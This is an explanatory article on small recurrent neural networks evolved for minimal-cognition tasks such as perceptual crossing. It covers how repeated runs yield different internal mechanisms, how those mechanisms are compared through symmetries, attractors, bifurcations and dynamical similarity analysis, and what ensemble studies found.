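# Different internal mechanisms in networks evolved separately for the same task

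## How are these agents evolved, and what happens when evolution is run again?

Researchers use artificial evolution to find small neural networks that control simulated agents. A computer scores a population of random networks, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. When researchers run the search again on the same task, changing only the random numbers, they often get an agent that performs just as well but works differently inside. In *The Dynamics of Social Interaction among Evolved Model Agents*, Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo collected 26 networks that solved one task almost perfectly. Eight of these can produce a steady rhythm while their input stays constant, and the other eighteen can't.

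### Minimal cognition

Most of this work belongs to a research program that the cognitive scientist Randall Beer set out in 1996. Its subject is "minimally cognitive behavior", which he defined as "the simplest behavior that raises cognitively interesting issues". Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, trace the program to a philosophical challenge from Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio, who argued in 1994 that cognitive science should study "representation-hungry" problems, such as memory or language, that seem to require some internal stand-in for things in the world. Beer responded by evolving small networks that handle simple problems of this sort and examining whether anything inside them deserves to be called a representation.

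The tasks include catching falling objects, telling two shapes apart, remembering where something was after it is out of view, and counting landmarks. In perceptual crossing, the task that Merritt and colleagues used, two agents move around a ring and must find each other by touch alone. Each agent can also bump into a fixed object or a "shadow" that copies the other agent's movements but senses nothing, and the agent must move on from both.

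Each model includes a simple brain, body and environment. An agent's movement changes what it senses next, so its behavior comes from the interaction of all three and may be hard to find in the network alone. Modeling all three also lets the researcher record every variable in the system, which nobody can do with an animal. Beer used "minimal cognition" to mean a method. In a later historical note, which Brancazio and Meyer discuss, he objected that people had started to use it as the name of a category of things.

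### The network

The usual controller is a continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN. With $N$ neurons and one sensor, each neuron $i$ obeys the equation

$$\tau_i \frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ji}\,\sigma(y_j + \theta_j) + g_i s, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the neuron's state, a number that changes over time. The term $-y_i$ pulls the state back toward zero when nothing else acts on it. A neuron with a large time constant $\tau_i$ responds slowly. A neuron's output is the sum of its state and its bias $\theta_j$, passed through the logistic function $\sigma$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The output is exactly one half when the state equals $-\theta_j$, so a neuron with a higher bias turns on more easily. The weight $w_{ji}$ multiplies the output of neuron $j$ on its way to neuron $i$. Positive weights excite neuron $i$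 and negative weights inhibit it. The sensor's reading is $s$, and $g_i$ is how strongly it affects neuron $i$.

*The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Beer, 2021) describes CTRNNs as arguably the simplest continuous-time model with the nonlinear dynamics and recurrent connections of a nervous system. A model neuron can represent the average firing rate of a nerve cell, a cell that signals without spikes, or a whole population of similar cells. CTRNNs are also universal approximators of dynamics, meaning that with enough neurons they can imitate practically any smooth system. In an earlier analysis, Beer gave a fairly complete catalog of what one- and two-neuron circuits can do and found that small circuits can behave chaotically.

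Suppose a network has three neurons, all connected to each other and to themselves, and one sensor that feeds all three. It has 18 parameters: nine weights between neurons, three sensor weights, three biases and three time constants. Every possible controller of this design is a point in an 18-dimensional space, and evolution searches that space for controllers that do the task well. A second sensor feeding all three neurons would add three more dimensions.

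### One evolutionary run

The search begins with a population of random genomes, each a list of the network's parameters. Settings vary between studies, but those in Izquierdo's *Evolution of Embodied Agents on a Numerical Cognition Task* are typical. The agents had to return to whichever of several identical landmarks had earlier held food, and they could succeed only by counting landmarks. The population held 96 genomes. Weights and biases could range from −16 to 16, and time constants from 1 to 15.

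The computer builds a network from each genome, places it in the simulated body and runs it through a set of trials. In the counting study, each agent's score, called its fitness, measured how close it stayed to the correct landmark late in each trial, over many arrangements of the landmarks. Izquierdo ranked the population by fitness, and genomes with a higher rank had a better chance of leaving offspring. Mutation then added a small random number to the parameters of each copy, and half the time the algorithm also mixed the parameters of two parents. The new population went through the same trials, and this cycle repeated for 10,000 generations. At the end, the researcher keeps only the best individual.

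Evolving these agents takes a lot of simulation. Merritt and colleagues tested each agent from 78 starting positions in each of three versions of the environment, or 234 trials per agent. With 96 agents and 1,000 generations, a single run required roughly 22 million trials.

Both fitness scores depend only on outward behavior. Izquierdo's score depends on where the agent's body is. Merritt and colleagues also gave extra points for repeatedly crossing the partner. Two networks that behave the same way would therefore get the same score, even if they worked differently inside.

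A computer generates its "random" numbers from a fixed formula, and the seed is the formula's starting number. Running the program again with the same seed gives exactly the same result. A new seed changes the initial genomes, the choice of parents, and every later mutation and exchange of parameters. The task, the body, the number of neurons, the permitted range of each parameter, the fitness function and the algorithm's settings stay the same. *PCE simulation toolkit*, a study of perceptual crossing with 40 seeds for each network size, reports that the seed affected only the evolutionary algorithm and that the trials had the same starting configurations for all seeds. Some other studies also randomize parts of the trials. Earlier simulations of perceptual crossing, for instance, varied the agents' starting positions at random, so two runs could differ somewhat in what the agents had to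 solve. Merritt and colleagues avoided this by using a fixed grid of positions.

Many evolutionary runs fail. Merritt and colleagues made 300 runs, 100 each for networks of two, three and four neurons, and 34 passed their threshold. Of those, 26 also passed a stricter test with a finer time step and 36,000 starting conditions. Researchers call a collection of successful networks like this an ensemble.

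Running evolution again with a new seed does not always produce a different mechanism. In *PCE simulation toolkit*, only two of the 40 runs with three-neuron networks produced a robust solution, and those two had very similar dynamics. Two networks are too few to show that a network of that size can solve the task in only one way.

### Fixed points, cycles and bifurcations

To compare networks, researchers hold the sensor at a constant value and ask where the state goes. A single neuron is enough to show most of the vocabulary. Give it a time constant of 1, a bias of −4 and a connection to itself with weight 8, and leave the sensor off. Its equation is then

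$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -y + 8\,\sigma(y - 4)$$

The right-hand side is zero, and the state stops changing, at three values of $y$: about 0.17, exactly 4, and about 7.83. These are called fixed points, or equilibria. The outer two are stable, since a state that starts nearby moves toward them. The middle one is a tipping point. A state that starts slightly below 4 falls to 0.17, where the neuron is almost off, and one that starts slightly above 4 rises to 7.83, where the neuron is almost fully on. In a network of several neurons, a tipping point of this kind usually attracts the state from some directions and repels it in others, and is called a saddle point.

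As a constant input to the neuron increases, the "off" point and the tipping point move toward each other, and at an input of about 1.07 they meet and vanish. Only the "on" point is left, so the neuron switches on. It stays on when the input is removed, which makes it a very simple memory. The meeting of the two points is a bifurcation, a change in the number, kind or stability of the places where the state can settle. This kind is called a saddle-node or fold bifurcation. Beer's general condition implies that a single neuron needs a self-weight above 4 to have a saddle-node bifurcation, because the slope of the logistic function is never more than a quarter.

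One neuron with a constant input can't oscillate, because its state moves along a line and can move in only one direction from each point. Two or more neurons can oscillate, because their combined state can settle onto a closed loop and keep traveling around it. If neighboring states spiral in toward the loop, it is a stable limit cycle. Limit cycles often arise through a Hopf bifurcation, in which a fixed point changes stability and a cycle appears or disappears around it.

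Merritt and colleagues found all of this in one three-neuron network. With the sensor off, the network has a single stable fixed point, and the agent moves steadily in one direction. When the sensor reading reaches 0.12 out of a maximum of 1, a Hopf bifurcation makes the fixed point unstable and produces a limit cycle. The cycle lasts until the reading is a little above 0.5, where a fold bifurcation ends it and leaves two stable fixed points with a saddle point between them.

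In the actual task, the sensor reading never stays constant for long. It rises and falls as the agent passes its partner, and the network's state moves toward one attractor after another, often without reaching it. When Merritt and colleagues traced the state during real encounters, they concluded that the limit cycle played no crucial part in how this agent tells a partner from a fixed object. So the eight networks with a cycle and the eighteen without one do differ in their dynamics, but this doesn't by itself prove that the two groups solve the task in different ways. A similar split appears in networks that are trained rather than evolved. *Task-Parametrized Dynamics* describes recurrent networks that keep track of time equally well with oscillating or non-oscillating activity.

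### Why researchers analyzed one agent

For a long time, researchers usually evolved several agents, picked the best and explained that one. The best-known example is Beer's 2003 analysis of an agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds. Fitzpatrick's *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana* describes the original 1996 setup, in which the agent slides left and right along the floor while a circle or a diamond falls from above. Seven fanned-out distance sensors feed seven sensory neurons. These connect to five fully interconnected neurons, which drive two motor neurons.

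Beer's analysis treated the agent and its surroundings as one system. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark describes one of its main tools, a three-dimensional plot of the object's height, its horizontal distance from the agent, and the output of a single neuron, which puts brain, body and world on equal terms. Beer concluded that the network by itself "does not 'know' the difference between circles and diamonds", and that the distinction arises only as the network, the body and the falling object interact. Clark thought the analysis was a tour de force, but questioned whether the approach would carry over to creatures that can know they are making a mistake while they make it. He did not ask whether another evolved agent would have looked the same.

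Analysis of this kind is slow, as Fitzpatrick's attempt shows. He evolved new agents for Beer's task and analyzed one in detail. He switched the falling shape in mid-flight to find when the agent commits to a decision. By varying the sizes of the objects, he found that every agent he had evolved relied on width, which was about 42 units for the diamonds and only 30 for the circles. He gave one sensor at a time the input for the wrong shape, which singled out two of the seven sensors, and he disturbed each of the five middle neurons in turn, which singled out two of those. Yet when he tried to trace what caused an early difference in one neuron's activity, he could say after much effort only that it correlated with the object's width, as did the activity of every other neuron. His agent's strategy was similar in outline to that of Beer's agent but differed in detail.

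Computing time also limited the number of runs. In *Evolution and Analysis of Dynamical Neural Networks for Agents Integrating Vision, Locomotion*, Gallagher and Beer evolved one-legged agents that walk to catch falling objects. They made five runs, each of which took about five days on a workstation of the time. A hundred runs would have taken well over a year on that machine.

There was also a good scientific reason to study a single agent. Brancazio and Meyer point out that these models can show what an explanation of some behavior does not need. One network that tells circles from diamonds without a dedicated circle detector is enough to show that this is possible, whatever the other runs produced. A problem arises only if a reader takes that one agent as a guide to how such tasks are solved in general.

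Gallagher and Beer analyzed only their best walker closely, and reported that the other four worked in a qualitatively similar way. Each had a leg rhythm that the rest of the network switched between swinging in place and stepping. But the agents varied greatly in which sensors mattered and how the switching happened.

Researchers kept reporting a single solution even after computers became faster. Candadai and Izquierdo (2020), in *Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks*, optimized 100 networks for a comparison task and showed the behavior of the best one. Earlier papers on perceptual crossing had described only agents that cross back and forth over each other without end. Izquierdo and his coworkers looked at whole ensembles and also found agents that cross a few times and then stay close together. Merritt and colleagues say it is unclear whether earlier searches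 had ever produced such agents, because most of the papers reported a single solution.

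## When do two networks that behave alike count as working differently?

Two evolutionary runs almost never end with the same weights. That alone is very little evidence that the networks work differently, because very different lists of weights can describe the same network.

### Differences that don't matter

The neurons of a CTRNN have numbers only because a computer has to store them in some order. If a programmer swaps neurons 2 and 3, along with their connections, biases, time constants and any wires to the motors, the genome changes but the network does exactly what it did before. There are $N!$ ways to number $N$ neurons, so a three-neuron network has 6 versions and a four-neuron network has 24.

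A logistic neuron can also be reversed without changing the network's behavior. Since $\sigma(-x) = 1 - \sigma(x)$, negating the neuron's total input changes its output from $o$ to $1 - o$, and adjusting the weights and biases elsewhere in the network can compensate. Suppose neuron A excites neuron B with weight 5, and B has a bias of −3. Together, A's output and B's bias contribute $5o - 3$ to B's input. If A is reversed, changing the weight to −5 and B's bias to 2 makes the contribution $-5(1 - o) + 2$, which is still $5o - 3$. Reversing A itself means changing the sign of its weights from the sensor and other neurons, keeping its self-weight $w$, and changing its bias from $\theta$ to $-\theta - w$.

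Each neuron's sign can be reversed and the neurons can be put in any order, so a network of $N$ neurons has $2^N N!$ equivalent versions. Three neurons give 48 versions and four give 384, although some may lie outside the range that evolution can search. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023) describes the same reversal in networks without loops, where the biases of the next layer absorb the leftover constant. It also lists ways for a larger network to hide redundant neurons, such as having several share the work of one or cancel each other out. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many more such symmetries, some of them continuous. For example, a ReLU neuron passes positive inputs on unchanged and blocks negative ones, so multiplying its incoming weights by any positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same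 factor does not change the network's output.

The raw distance between two networks' weights exaggerates how different the networks are. Two runs could find the same mechanism with weights that are far apart.

In *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, Albertini and Sontag proved that if two networks in a broad class of recurrent networks give the same output for every possible input, then renumbering neurons and flipping signs turns one into the other. The theorem requires that the neurons' output function be odd, like tanh, and that each neuron receive its own distinct external input. The network must also be "observable", which means that for any two starting states some input would produce different outputs. The networks' equation also differs slightly from that of a CTRNN. For evolved agents, the important condition is that the outputs match for every possible input. Two agents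 that do equally well on a task have only had to cope with the inputs that the task produced, so their networks can differ by much more than numbering and signs.

Distance between weights is a poor guide to whether two networks work differently, even after a correction for symmetry. Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, trained a 72-neuron network to store a short sequence and then replay it with no further input. Dräger rewrote the connections between neurons in a form that separates them into blocks, then deleted one block at a time. Deleting one block left the replay perfect, but deleting another reduced accuracy to about 64 percent, where guessing would give 50. So a small change to the weights can ruin behavior that a large one leaves intact. Dräger cautions that a deletion may be harmless only because the network's activity never used that part of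 its range during the task.

### Four levels of comparison

*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,400 trained networks by their weights, neural dynamics and behavior. For evolved agents, it helps to separate the attractors a network has from the states its activity reaches, because a network can have attractors that its activity never approaches.

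| Level | Two networks match if |
|---|---|
| Parameters | renumbering and reversing neurons turns one set of parameters into the other |
| Attractors and bifurcations | they have the same arrangement of attractors at each constant input, and it changes in the same order as the input varies |
| Visited dynamics | their activity passes through corresponding parts of that arrangement during the task |
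| Strategy | their agents solve the task with the same pattern of outward behavior |

The precise meaning of "the same arrangement" is topological equivalence. A network's possible states can be thought of as points on a rubber sheet, with lines showing how each state moves. Two networks are topologically equivalent if one could stretch and bend the first sheet, without tearing or gluing it, until its lines lie on top of the second network's lines and run in the same direction. Stretching preserves the number of fixed points, whether each is stable, whether there are cycles, and which regions lead to which attractor, but not positions, distances or speeds. A stricter relation, topological conjugacy, also preserves timing.

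The single neuron from the previous section, with self-weight 8 and bias −4, had two stable fixed points and a tipping point between them. A neuron with self-weight 6 and bias −3 has the same arrangement, with fixed points at about 0.42, 3 and 5.58, so the two neurons are topologically equivalent. A neuron with self-weight 3 and bias −1.5 has only one fixed point, so it is not equivalent to the other two, because stretching cannot change the number of fixed points.

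Beer worked out where in the parameter space of a CTRNN such changes happen. Saddle-node and Hopf bifurcations each occupy surfaces with one dimension fewer than the space, and these surfaces divide it into regions. If gradually changing the parameters turns one network into another without crossing any bifurcation, the two normally have the same arrangement, however far apart their weights are.

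A match at one level doesn't guarantee a match at the next. The neurons with self-weights 8 and 6 both lose their "off" state as a constant input increases, but the first loses it at an input of about 1.07 and the second at about 0.42. If both start in the "off" state and the sensor never delivers more than 0.8, the first stays off and the second switches on, so they use different parts of the same arrangement.

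Near a bifurcation, networks with different attractors can behave alike for a short time. A neuron with self-weight 4.1 and bias −2.05 has two stable states, while one with self-weight 3.9 and bias −1.95 has only one. If each starts 0.1 above its central fixed point, with a time constant of 1, then after ten time units the first is about 0.13 above it and the second about 0.08. In a short trial, an agent might behave much the same with either neuron, even though a list of attractors would put them in different classes. A network can also have an attractor that does nothing for the task, like the limit cycle that Merritt and colleagues found in one of their agents.

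### Two neurons and one target

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to follow completely. Their network has two neurons, no sensor and no biases:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 + a\tanh x_1 + b\tanh x_2$$

$$\frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_2 + c\tanh x_1 + d\tanh x_2$$

The state starts at $(1, 0)$ and must be at $(0, 1)$ at time 10. The error depends only on the state at time 10 and is half its squared distance from the target. Turner and colleagues trained 10,000 of these networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training changed only the four weights $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, which each started at a random value between −1.5 and 1.5.

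The symmetries described above can't explain any differences among the solutions, because swapping the two neurons would also swap the start and the target, and reversing a neuron would make one of them negative.

The networks' solutions still differed qualitatively, and Turner and colleagues show an example of each of three kinds. One network has a stable fixed point near the target, so its state arrives and stays there. Another has a limit cycle that passes near the target, so its state keeps going around. The third has only a passing surge of activity near the target. Its state is in the right place at time 10, then gradually decays to zero.

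A solution with a fixed point is easy to build by hand, with $a$ and $b$ set to 0 and $d$ set to 1.313. The first neuron fades to zero by itself, and the second then has a stable fixed point at 1. The weight $c$ only has to push the second neuron off zero in the right direction, and any value of $c$ from 0.5 to 2 brings that neuron within about 2 percent of 1 at time 10. Because $\tanh(-x) = -\tanh x$, the network also has a stable fixed point at $(0, -1)$, which it never reaches during the task.

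The freedom in $c$ is part of a general pattern. The task puts two conditions on four weights, which normally leaves a two-dimensional surface of solutions. Turner and colleagues examined the plane through their three examples, and this plane accounted for 94 percent of the variation among all the solutions. Some solutions on the plane lie along a continuous manifold, a connected set on which one can change the weights gradually and still hit the target. Others lie on separate islands, surrounded by weights that miss it. A bifurcation occurs partway along the continuous manifold, so networks on it can have different attractors.

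A linear version of the task, which Turner and colleagues also analyzed, makes this less mysterious. Drop the tanh and let the network take just two steps. At each step the new $x_1$ is $ax_1 + bx_2$ and the new $x_2$ is $cx_1 + dx_2$. From $(1, 0)$ the state goes to $(a, c)$ and then to $(a^2 + bc,\; c(a + d))$. To land on $(0, 1)$, the weights must satisfy

$$a^2 + bc = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad c(a + d) = 1$$

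Any $a$ and any nonzero $c$ can be chosen, and they determine the other two weights. Solutions with positive $c$ form one connected sheet, and those with negative $c$ form another. Since $c = 0$ never works, any gradual change from one sheet to the other passes through weights that miss the target.

Now look at what happens within the positive sheet. Set $a$ and $b$ to 0, which makes $d$ equal to $1/c$:

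| $c$ | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | fades to zero |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | stays forever |
| 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | grows without limit |

Every row solves the task perfectly, and the weights can change continuously from the top row to the bottom while the network still hits the target. Yet the long-run behavior changes completely at $c = 1$. The same sheet includes a network that rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step. The state also reaches the target on time, then circles forever. In this linear version, the state stays fixed or circles at a constant size only if the weights are exactly right. In the full network, tanh levels off and stops the growth, so stable fixed points and limit cycles can exist over a range of weights.

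All the successful networks appear to do the same thing to an observer who records only their state at time 10. Watching them from the start until then might reveal that they take different routes, but not whether the state will stay, circle or fade. Long after time 10, the three examples are in completely different states.

Whether these count as different mechanisms depends on what we want to explain. Nothing after time 10 matters for the task as set, so explaining why the network succeeds requires only the route it took. Predicting what it will do in a longer trial requires knowing the attractors. Turner and colleagues count two solutions as different if they differ qualitatively either in their activity on the trained task or in their response to conditions outside it, and they apply the same test to three larger tasks. They chose these criteria because experimenters could in principle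 measure both in an animal.

The kinds of solution also depend on the neuron model. When Turner and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, no network ended up with a limit cycle, and in some networks the activity passed through the target and then grew without bound.

### Dynamical similarity analysis

If a network has only two neurons, a researcher can draw on paper every path its activity takes. Larger networks need an automatic comparison. *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues) proposed one called dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which starts from recordings of each network's activity at regular intervals.

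A single snapshot may not be enough to predict the next one. A photograph of a pendulum at the bottom of its swing doesn't show which way it is moving, but two photographs in quick succession do. DSA therefore joins each snapshot with several earlier ones into one long list of numbers, a step called delay embedding. With enough delays, this can recover the dynamics of the whole system even if the recording covers only part of it.

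DSA then reduces these long lists to their main patterns of variation, $v$, and finds the matrix $A$ that best predicts each one from the one before:

$$v(t+1) \approx A\,v(t)$$

This matrix is the fitted linear operator. Koopman theory explains why a linear rule can describe a nonlinear network. A nonlinear system follows an exactly linear rule if it is described with enough measured quantities, in general infinitely many. The delays provide a finite approximation.

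Finally, DSA compares the two matrices. The axes of each are arbitrary, so it searches for the rotation or reflection $C$ that brings them closest together:

$$d(A_1, A_2) = \min_{C} \left\lVert A_1 - C A_2 C^{-1} \right\rVert$$

$C$ appears twice because the comparison has to rotate the states and their directions of movement together. Rotating only the directions could turn a stable fixed point into an unstable one. A distance of zero means the fitted rules are identical apart from the choice of axes.

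Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 networks trained to remember the latest pulse, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. All the networks solve the task with eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of remembered pulses, arranged like the corners of a cube. A standard comparison of the shapes of their activity grouped the networks by architecture. DSA placed them all close together, which is correct if the question is about attractors.

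In an opposite test, Ostrow and colleagues took three systems with different attractors (two stable points, a line of stable points and a single stable point) and adjusted the inputs until the average paths were indistinguishable. Comparing shapes failed to separate the systems, but DSA separated them almost perfectly. This worked because each run contained random noise, and how a system recovers from a small disturbance depends on its attractors.

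That test also points to a limitation of DSA, which uses only the recorded activity and so can't detect an attractor that the activity never approaches. When DSA is applied to an agent doing its task, it measures something closer to the visited dynamics than to the full arrangement of attractors. DSA is also sensitive to speed, so two networks that travel around similar loops at different rates have different fitted matrices even though they are topologically equivalent.

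The original method also does not account for how inputs affect the dynamics, as Huang, Ostrow and colleagues point out. This matters a great deal for evolved agents, because their inputs depend on their own movements. Two similar networks could receive quite different inputs and so look less alike than they are.

Ostrow and colleagues present DSA as a measure of how far two systems are from being conjugate. Two systems are conjugate if some relabeling of states turns one into the other, so that running the first and then relabeling gives the same result as relabeling and then running the second. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that DSA can separate systems that are conjugate and match systems that aren't. A relabeling can stretch some regions and squeeze others, which the rotation in DSA can't undo. In one test, both systems moved toward a single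 fixed point and one was a relabeled copy of the other, but the DSA distance, scaled for the size of the matrices, climbed from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the relabeling became more distorted. The paper also gives a mathematical example of two systems whose exact linear descriptions match even though they have different numbers of repeating cycles and so can't be conjugate.

These failures don't happen every time. The DSA distance stayed near zero when Ostrow and colleagues strongly distorted the activity of a network whose stable states form a ring, and it jumped when they cut the ring open into a line. A small distance is only evidence of shared dynamics, though, and a large one doesn't prove that two networks work differently. Godara and colleagues' alternative method searches only for genuine relabelings, and in the same test its distance never rose above about 0.08. However, they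 had given it a family of relabelings that included the correct one, and someone comparing two evolved networks wouldn't have such a family.

Researchers who evolve agents have an advantage over those who record from brains because they know the network's equations. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) describes a method that uses the equations to compare the direction of movement at each state. It needs no simulated runs, so it doesn't depend on which states a run happened to visit. For a network of three or four neurons, a researcher can often skip the similarity score and trace the state's path among the attractors, as Merritt and colleagues did.

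## What have repeated runs on minimal-cognition tasks shown?

Merritt and colleagues (*Artificial Life*, 2023) examined all 26 networks that reliably solved the perceptual crossing task. They compared the agents' strategies, looked for limit cycles in each network, and tested whether agents from different runs could find each other.

### Finding a partner by touch

Psychologists first ran the task with people, who pressed a button whenever they believed they had met the other participant. In the simulated version, the ring is 600 units long. Each agent is two units wide and has one sensor, which responds the same way to the partner, the partner's shadow and a fixed object. During evolution, both agents have the same network but face each other, so they move around the ring in opposite directions until one of them touches something.

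A trial lasts 800 units of time, and the score depends on the average distance between the agents during the second half. The score is 1 if they stay in contact and 0 if they stay on opposite sides of the ring. Two agents that circled in opposite directions and ignored everything would score about 0.5, because they would be a quarter of the ring apart on average.

In earlier experiments, the same group had found that many agents relied on the objects they were supposed to ignore. For example, meeting the partner's shadow could prepare an agent to stay with whatever it touched next. Merritt and colleagues therefore also tested every agent in rings without fixed objects and in rings without shadows.

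They also worried that agents might exploit the simulation itself. A computer simulates continuous movement in small time steps, and in preliminary work most agents that had evolved with large steps failed when the steps were made smaller, because their success had depended on a quirk of the simulation. The stricter test, with its 36,000 starting positions, therefore also used steps a fifth as long as those in evolution and trials twice as long. On this test, eight of the 34 networks that had passed the original threshold of 0.99 fell below it. Without the test, some of the differences between networks might only have been different ways of exploiting the simulation.

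### Two strategies

The 26 robust networks include both perpetual crossers, which never stop crossing, and minimal crossers, which stop after a few passes and stay close together. Merritt and colleagues classified an agent as a perpetual crosser if it crossed at all in the last 100 units of time, and as a minimal crosser otherwise.

| Neurons | Runs above 0.99 (of 100) | Robust networks | Perpetual crossers | Minimal crossers |
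|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 (2 with a limit cycle) |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 3 (2 with a limit cycle) | 7 (2 with a limit cycle) |
| 4 | 19 | 13 | 5 (2 with a limit cycle) | 8 (none with a limit cycle) |

In one passage of their manuscript, Merritt and colleagues give the number of four-neuron perpetual crossers as four, but their percentages, their statistical test and the total of 13 all require five.

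Minimal crossers outnumbered perpetual crossers 18 to 8, although the scoring favored perpetual crossing. Agents earned extra points for crossing only if they had already scored above 0.99, so a run could reach that level with either strategy.

### Inside one perpetual crosser

Merritt and colleagues traced the bifurcations of their best three-neuron perpetual crosser. In a typical trial, one of the two agents runs into its fixed object and turns back toward it three times before moving on. Soon afterward it meets its partner's shadow. It slows down and turns around, but the shadow keeps moving away, and the agent resumes its course after fewer contacts than it made with the fixed object. When it meets the partner itself, it again turns back three times, but the partner also turns back, and they keep crossing each other until the trial ends.

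The network's attractors explain most of this. With the sensor off, the network has a fixed point that drives the agent in one direction. With the sensor fully on, it has two stable fixed points, but its state only ever approaches one of them, which drives the agent the other way. Touching something therefore turns the agent around, and losing contact sends it forward again. A partner that reacts the same way keeps coming back into contact, so the switching can continue indefinitely. With a fixed object the pattern eventually breaks down, and a shadow moves out of reach too quickly for the pattern to start.

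The limit cycle exists only between these extremes, from the Hopf bifurcation at a sensor reading of 0.12 to the fold bifurcation, which Merritt and colleagues place at 0.54 in one passage and at 0.58 in another. The cycle plays no crucial part in telling a partner from a fixed object. When Merritt and colleagues plotted the network's state during real encounters, they found that the agent moves back and forth because its sensor keeps switching on and off as it crosses its partner, not because of the limit cycle.

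The formula for the sensor suggests why the cycle matters so little. At a distance $d$ from the middle of an object, the reading is

$$s(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{8(d-1)}}$$

This lies between 0.12 and 0.58 only when $d$ is between about 0.96 and 1.25, so the cycle exists only in a band about 0.3 units wide on each side of an object. At its usual speed of around 0.4, the agent crosses that band in less than one unit of time, and no neuron could evolve a time constant shorter than one unit. The network therefore has very little time to follow the cycle before it disappears. But the agent slows down near objects, so the plotted paths are also needed to tell whether the network follows the cycle.

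Merritt and colleagues caution that they analyzed one network with its sensor held constant, whereas two interacting agents form a larger system with twice as many neurons. They couldn't rule out that this larger system has cycles of its own that do matter.

In the full ensemble of 26 networks, 4 of the 8 perpetual crossers and 4 of the 18 minimal crossers have a limit cycle. The association between having a cycle and crossing perpetually is not statistically significant (p = 0.34), but the sample could easily be too small to detect a real one. Both strategies occur with and without a cycle, so grouping the networks by their attractors gives different groups from grouping them by their behavior.

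### A second agent with a different mechanism

In 2025, Severino, Winkler and Barwich repeated almost the same experiment in *The Effect of Timescale Dependence on Dyadic Interactions*, with 1,000 runs of three-neuron networks. Of these, 183 scored above 0.99, and 111 of those 183 also passed the stricter test. That is about one run in nine, close to the one in ten that Merritt and colleagues found.

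They also analyzed one agent in detail, and it works differently. As its sensor turns on, its network goes through two fold bifurcations, which divide the possible states into two regions, one leading to movement in each direction. Contact with either a partner or a fixed object starts a brief oscillation. If the oscillation lasts long enough, it moves the network's state into a range where the two regions matter. With a partner, the oscillation dies down, the state settles at a stable fixed point, and the agent drifts along with its partner. With a fixed object, the state can't settle and goes through longer and longer swings until the agent moves past the object and loses contact.

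The agent that Merritt and colleagues analyzed keeps oscillating when it has found its partner, while the later agent keeps oscillating when it has not. The division between the two regions also helps the later agent distinguish partner from object, whereas the earlier agent never uses one of its two "on" states.

This is good evidence that separate runs can find different internal processes for telling the same things apart. It is weaker evidence that different mechanisms can produce the same strategy, because the agents also behave differently once they have found a partner. A better test would compare agents with the same strategy. The three-neuron perpetual crossers would be obvious candidates, since two have a limit cycle and one doesn't, but Merritt and colleagues didn't compare the paths these agents' states take during the task.

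Severino and colleagues found some agreement within their ensemble. They sped up or slowed down both the movement and the network of one agent's partner. Their main example, and other agents with a similar mechanism, could cope with a partner running up to about ten times faster or slower than normal. Beyond that, the network's state followed much the same path with a slow partner as with a fixed object, and much the same path with a fast partner as with a shadow. The exact limits varied slightly between agents. Severino and colleagues don't report how many of the 111 networks share this mechanism.

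### Pairing agents from different runs

Every agent in these two ensembles had evolved with an exact copy of itself as its partner. Merritt and colleagues paired agents from different runs to test whether they could also find partners that weren't copies of themselves. They tested every combination of nine three-neuron networks and, separately, every combination of twelve four-neuron networks, although the second number is thirteen elsewhere in the manuscript.

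The three-neuron pairs scored 0.779 on average (range 0.478 to 1), and the four-neuron pairs scored slightly higher, at 0.841 (range 0.511 to 1). These averages are somewhat misleading, because most pairs either found each other reliably or did little better than chance. Networks that had been practically indistinguishable when paired with their own copies now performed very differently.

Even the agents' places on the ring could affect their score. Networks 8 and 9 in the three-neuron group scored a perfect 1 in one arrangement and 0.673 with their places swapped. Merritt and colleagues didn't investigate why.

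Networks with similar parameters tended to perform better together. The correlation between parameter distance and performance was −0.515 for three neurons and −0.266 for four, so distance accounts for about 27 percent of the variation in performance in the smaller networks and 7 percent in the larger ones. These figures may overstate the relationship, because the data include each agent paired with its own copy, and the reported p-values fit a number of pairs that includes these copies. Such pairs have a distance of zero and a near-perfect score, so they would produce some correlation even if distance made no difference when different agents were paired.

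Distance between parameters is also a crude measure of how differently two networks work, for the reasons given in the previous section. Merritt and colleagues tried another measure of similarity and got nearly the same correlations. They also sorted the networks into clusters with similar parameters, but agents from the same cluster didn't consistently work well together. In their manuscript they describe the question as inconclusive, but in the abstract of the published article they state that genotypic distance does not predict performance.

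The agents' attractors and strategies were no better at predicting a pair's success. Pairs did not perform detectably better or worse when both agents had a limit cycle, when one particular agent had one, or when both were perpetual crossers or both minimal crossers. A pair's success is therefore poor evidence that its two agents have similar internal mechanisms.

The direction in which agents move when they touch nothing could be a simpler explanation for some of the failures, though Merritt and colleagues don't test it. Two copies of one network always travel toward each other around the ring, but agents from two runs that had settled on opposite directions would travel the same way around. At similar speeds, they might take a very long time to meet, so they could fail as a pair even if their networks responded to a partner in much the same way.

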